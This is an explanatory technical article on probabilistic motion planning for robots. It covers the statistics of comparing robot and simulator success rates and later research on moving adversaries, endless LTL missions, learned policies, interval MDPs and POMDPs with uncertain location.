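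These tests cannot support that conclusion. They assume that the two success rates are equal and give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually conclude that the rates differ if this probability is below 5%. A higher probability means that the data are compatible with equal rates, but they may also be compatible with quite different ones. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list the belief that a nonsignificant result proves the tested hypothesis as a common error, and add that small studies can easily miss even large effects.

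If the robot's true success rate on Specification 6 were 0.50, well below the simulated 0.642, a chi-square test on 35 runs would miss the difference more than half the time.

An equivalence test is a better way to show that two rates match. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the method in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter in practice, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. For the RIDE results, the test would rule out differences between the robot and the simulator of more than about 16 percentage points, but it would be inconclusive for a margin of 10 points.

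The number of runs was not unusual for robotics. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit robot manipulation evaluations to 10 to 60 trials, and researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands.

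Simulations can sometimes reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still obtain a valid confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method of this kind that saves up to a quarter of the real trials when matched real and simulated trials tend to have the same outcome, but none when the outcomes are unrelated. This method would probably have helped little in RIDE, where every run of a mission starts from the same place and random noise largely determines whether the run succeeds.

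Recording each run in more detail would probably have helped more. The survey describes a case in which researchers needed 80 trials to show a difference between two robots' policies when they recorded only success or failure, but only 18 when they scored progress on a continuous scale. In RIDE, the robot reads tags at every boundary, so each run also shows what happened at every intersection on the route. The 70 mission runs could have tested many more of the model's transition probabilities than the four the researchers checked separately.

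### Computing time

Specifications 8 and 9 took the most computation because each required solving two linear programs. Their policies still took only 0.053 and 0.059 seconds to compute on a desktop computer with two quad-core processors. Building the model by simulation took about 8 hours.

The model does not depend on the mission, so users can reuse it for many missions. If a corridor becomes Unsafe but its layout stays the same, the user only has to change a label and compute a new policy. Moving a wall or redesigning a primitive would require new simulations, at least for the affected states. Lahijanian and colleagues considered the method reasonably scalable and reported that computing a policy for a vehicle-control problem with more than 1,000 states took 4 minutes on the same computer.

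## Later studies that relaxed the assumptions

The method that Lahijanian and colleagues published in 2012 assumes a fixed map, a mission that ends, a model small enough to build in full, exact transition probabilities and a robot that always knows its location. Several groups, many of them including Lahijanian, have relaxed these assumptions, in some cases before the 2012 article appeared. The extensions usually need more computation or give weaker guarantees. Uncertain location is the hardest problem, because no algorithm can solve it exactly in every case.

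### Moving adversaries

Cizelj, Ding and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistically Safe Vehicle Control in a Hostile Environment*, planned the motion of a helicopter that must collect a load in one region of a city and deliver it to another. The regions contain fixed obstacles and adversaries that move between regions.

They modeled the adversaries' movements as Poisson processes, so an adversary is equally likely to move at any moment, however long it has stayed put. The vehicle's crossing times follow the same pattern. The chance that a particular event happens first is then its rate divided by the total rate of all events. In one of their examples, the vehicle finishes crossing at a rate of 0.5. Two adversaries in its region each leave at a rate of 0.3, and an expected 7.6 adversaries next door each enter at a rate of 0.3. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 + 2.28 = 3.38, so the vehicle has about a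 15% chance of getting across before any adversary moves.

Each state of the MDP includes where the vehicle entered its current region, how many adversaries and obstacles that region contains, and whether the vehicle has survived. It also includes a probability distribution over the number of adversaries in each neighboring region, because the vehicle can detect only those in its own region and those that cross its borders. Each crossing changes the state, so the policy can then choose a new exit.

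The rule for updating these distributions is approximate. Suppose a neighboring region can hold at most six adversaries, and the counts 2 to 6 have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The vehicle then sees an adversary enter that region, so it cannot have been full. The rule splits the 0.4 assigned to a full region equally among the other four counts, then raises each count by one. Ordinary conditional probability would instead divide the other four probabilities by their sum, 0.6.

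| Adversaries after the arrival | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Conditional probability | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0 |

The equal split gives a 10% chance that the region is now full. This would require it to have held five adversaries before, which the original distribution ruled out. The rule for departures fails to account for a crowded region being more likely to lose an adversary. If two and four adversaries were equally likely before one left, the departure should make an earlier count of four twice as likely as two.

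In the harder version of the case study, five of the eleven regions between the endpoints start with seven to nine adversaries each, and the best probability of success is 0.141. In the easier version, no region starts with more than six, and the best probability is 0.805. Read literally, however, the formula expresses the probability of reaching the pick-up region alive with some chance of delivery remaining, so these figures do not include the risk between pick-up and delivery.

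The predictions also depend on an assumed chance of loss to adversaries. Cizelj and colleagues had no data on such losses, so they set the chance at 0.01n² for n adversaries, which is 9% for three and 64% for eight. Their formula for combining this with the danger from obstacles gives zero whenever either danger is zero, so a region full of adversaries but free of obstacles would count as perfectly safe. Cizelj and colleagues show one sample run for each version but no success rates to compare with the predictions.

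The MDP had 1,079 states and took 4 minutes to solve, matching the vehicle-control problem that the 2012 article cites as evidence of scalability. Building the model took another 14 minutes.

In their 2011 paper on LTL, Ding and colleagues allowed a simpler kind of change, in which a region's labels can differ from visit to visit. For example, a parking space may be free with a known probability each time the robot arrives, regardless of what it found before. This suits conditions that change quickly compared with the robot's travel time, but not lasting ones, such as a door that stays locked for a week.

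### Missions without an end

The main purpose of that paper was to plan missions that never finish, such as a patrol, unlike the missions in the maze.

The method translates the LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels along the robot's path and tracks progress on the mission. It then builds a larger MDP, called the product, whose states pair a robot state with an automaton state. A run succeeds if it visits certain pairs infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. The algorithm finds groups of pairs in which the robot can stay forever and meet this condition with probability 1. It then maximizes the probability of reaching such a group by solving the same kind of linear program used for a single "until".

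In their example, a robot repeatedly collects a surveillance order, travels to one of two regions, and must observe an event there before collecting the next order. In one region it sees the event on only 80% of visits. The robot's MDP has 15 states and the automaton has 52, so the product has 780. The computation took about 7 seconds and found a policy that succeeds with probability 1, since the robot can go back whenever it misses the event.

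The automaton is the main computational burden. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the number of properties, though it is usually much smaller. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a different type of automaton that is typically smaller than the one in the 2011 method.

When many policies complete a mission with probability 1, some may still waste time or fuel. In *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding, Smith and colleagues therefore minimize the average cost per cycle, such as the cost between one pick-up and the next. In a ten-state delivery example, the algorithm reduced this cost from 330 under one starting policy to the optimum of 62.4 in at most three updates. The method applies only if some policy completes the mission with probability 1, and even then the algorithm sometimes has to stop at a policy that is not optimal.

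### Models too large to build in full

All these methods need the transition probabilities for every state and action. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal Logic Motion Control using Actor-Critic Methods*, tried to avoid this by learning a policy from simulated runs and estimating probabilities only for the states and actions that occurred in those runs.

Their policy has two adjustable numbers. One controls how strongly the robot avoids the neighborhood of states where the mission has become impossible, and the other controls how strongly it favors getting closer to the goal. The policy scores every sequence of two actions and picks one at random, with better-scoring sequences more likely. Computing the scores requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

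The learning algorithm repeats the mission in simulation and counts the failures before each success. A policy that succeeds with probability p fails (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding, so lowering this average raises p. One part of the algorithm, the critic, estimates how the two numbers affect the average, and the other, the actor, adjusts the numbers to lower it.

The test used a simulated maze with 84 intersections, which gave 608 robot states. The automaton had 17 states, so the product had 10,336. The best possible policy succeeded with probability 0.92, and the learned policy with probability 0.75.

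Ding and colleagues report that learning required at most 1,100 sets of transition probabilities, compared with around 30,000 for the exact solution. This comparison seems to overstate the saving. Counting every robot state 17 times, once for each automaton state, gives roughly the larger figure. But the robot moves in the same way whatever stage the mission has reached, so the same simulations can be used for all 17 copies. Half of the 608 robot states are in corridors and have one primitive each, and the rest have at most three, so the exact solution needed at most 1,216 sets. A larger saving is possible in environments where sample runs visit only a small part of the map.

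The method gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. The authors prove only that it reaches a local optimum, where small changes to the two numbers bring no improvement, and they give no bound on how much better another policy could be. The method also does not compute the learned policy's probability of success. They obtained the 0.75 figure from the full model, which a user of the method would not have, though the user could estimate the probability by running the policy many times.

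### Unknown probabilities

To plan for the worst case in an interval MDP, the algorithm assumes that an opponent picks the actual transition probabilities within their ranges after seeing the robot's action. It looks for the policy most likely to succeed against this opponent. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the robot will succeed with at least the probability calculated for that worst case.

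Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, applied this approach to systems whose position varies continuously. Their method divides the space into regions and treats each as a state. The probability of moving from one region to another depends on the exact starting point, so the method uses the lowest and highest probabilities over all points in the starting region. These ranges account for differences between points in the same region, but the method still assumes that the equations of motion and the noise distribution are correct.

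One of their examples has four states, and the mission is to reach R2 within two steps without entering R3. From the initial state q0, the system moves to q1 with probability at least 0.95. At q1, one action leads to R2 with a probability between 0.15 and 0.20, and the other with a probability between 0.50 and 0.56. The algorithm chooses the second action. In the worst case, the system succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48, and in the best case with probability 0.56.

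To find the worst case, the algorithm ranks the possible next states by their chance of success. It gives every state its minimum probability, then distributes the rest up to each state's maximum, starting with the states least likely to lead to success. If the gap between the worst and best cases is too wide, it splits the regions that contribute most to the gap and repeats the calculation.

This splitting is slow. In the main case study, a two-dimensional system could switch between three sets of dynamics. The map started with 16 regions, and the algorithm made 609 refinements to narrow the gap to less than 0.05 wherever the result was uncertain. The final model had 4,489 states. Building and refining it took about 367 hours, just over two weeks, and computing the policy took 2.2 hours.

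Lahijanian also worked on faster planners with Ryan Luna, Mark Moll and Lydia Kavraki. Their 2014 paper, *Fast Stochastic Motion Planning with Optimality Guarantees using Local Policy Reconfiguration*, describes a planner that precomputes several local policies for moving between neighboring regions and uses an interval MDP to choose among them. In *Asymptotically Optimal Stochastic Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (2015), they combine the interval MDP with an automaton for the mission. They show that the policy converges to the optimum as the regions become smaller. In simulations, the planner found good policies in seconds, orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

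The ranges could be confidence intervals that account for sampling error in the maze experiments. If a turn succeeded in 450 of 500 simulations, the 95% interval for its true probability would start at about 0.87. The worst-case probability of completing four such turns in a row would then be 0.87⁴, or about 0.57, compared with an estimate of 0.66. This worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that all four estimates are too high by the full margin. But four 95% intervals have less than a 95% chance of all being correct, so a strict guarantee would need wider ones.

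Much of the later work is on making interval models smaller or faster to solve. *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, by Cauchi, Laurenti, Lahijanian and colleagues, uses these models for systems with linear dynamics and missions of finite or infinite length. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, by Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, uses a new class of interval model to extend the approach to nonlinear systems.

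In a doctoral thesis on the problem, Badings (2025) notes that uncertain transition probabilities make many existing algorithms inapplicable. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* covers cases where some of the uncertainty has no known probabilities. An action leads with a known probability to a set of states, but the model does not specify which state in the set will result. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

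### Unknown location

A robot that cannot observe its state directly can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose it is equally likely to be at a four-way or a three-way intersection, and its scanner detects an opening straight ahead. If the scanner detects one 90% of the time at the four-way intersection and 20% of the time at the other, the robot's belief that it is at the four-way intersection rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Planning for a POMDP means choosing an action for each of infinitely many beliefs, so a linear program with one variable per state no longer works.

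Lahijanian and colleagues left this problem open in 2012, but Madani and coauthors had already shown in 2003 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a target with more than a given probability. In *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014), Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues explain that it is also undecidable whether a policy can satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1. The question becomes decidable if the policy may use only finite memory, but the worst-case running time is exponential. Chatterjee and colleagues developed heuristics that solved several standard robotics examples.

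Researchers have therefore turned to approximation. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapted planners that compute values only for a selected set of beliefs. These planners use a discount factor, which reduces the value of later success. With a factor of 0.95, success after 50 steps counts about 8% as much as immediate success.

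*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can distort the result. Ho and Lahijanian were at the University of Colorado Boulder, and some coauthors were at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The table gives the bounds computed for one grid-navigation problem, first by a standard discounted planner and then by the paper's own algorithm.

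| Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 | 0.380 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 | 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| None (new algorithm) | 0.782 | 0.783 |

A factor very close to 1 works here, but not in problems where the robot can keep returning to the same beliefs. In one refueling problem, the standard planner's bounds with a factor of 0.99999 were 0.218 and 0.987. The new algorithm narrowed them to 0.445 and 0.446 in 20 seconds.

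It starts with a lower bound from simple policies that ignore observations. It then gets an upper bound by solving the problem as if the robot could see its state, which is valid because better information cannot reduce the best achievable probability. For the same reason, the probabilities from the 2012 method are upper bounds for a robot that moves in the same way but is unsure of its location.

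The algorithm then explores beliefs where the two bounds are far apart and uses what it finds to tighten them. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the search. Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound converges to the optimum if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The upper bound may never converge. On the largest refueling problem, the lower bound reached 0.328, compared with 0.204 for the best competing method, but the upper bound was still 0.999.

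The algorithm handles missions that a robot completes in finite time, but not endless patrols. An automaton first turns each mission into the problem of reaching a target. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) presents the first sound and practical algorithm for all LTL missions in POMDPs. The new algorithm searches for policies with the highest verifiable probability of success, since finding the true optimum is undecidable.

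Uncertainty about the robot's location also changes when a mission's conditions count as true. In *Planning with SiMBA* (2022), "the robot is in region A" is true if its probability under the belief is high enough, such as above 0.95. The negation, "the robot is not in A", is then true even if the probability of being in A is 0.90. A user who wants the robot to stay out of A must write a separate condition that limits this probability to a small value.

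*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) addresses uncertain location and uncertain probabilities together. It treats the problem as a game in which the players have incomplete information, and it covers a class of missions that includes all of LTL.
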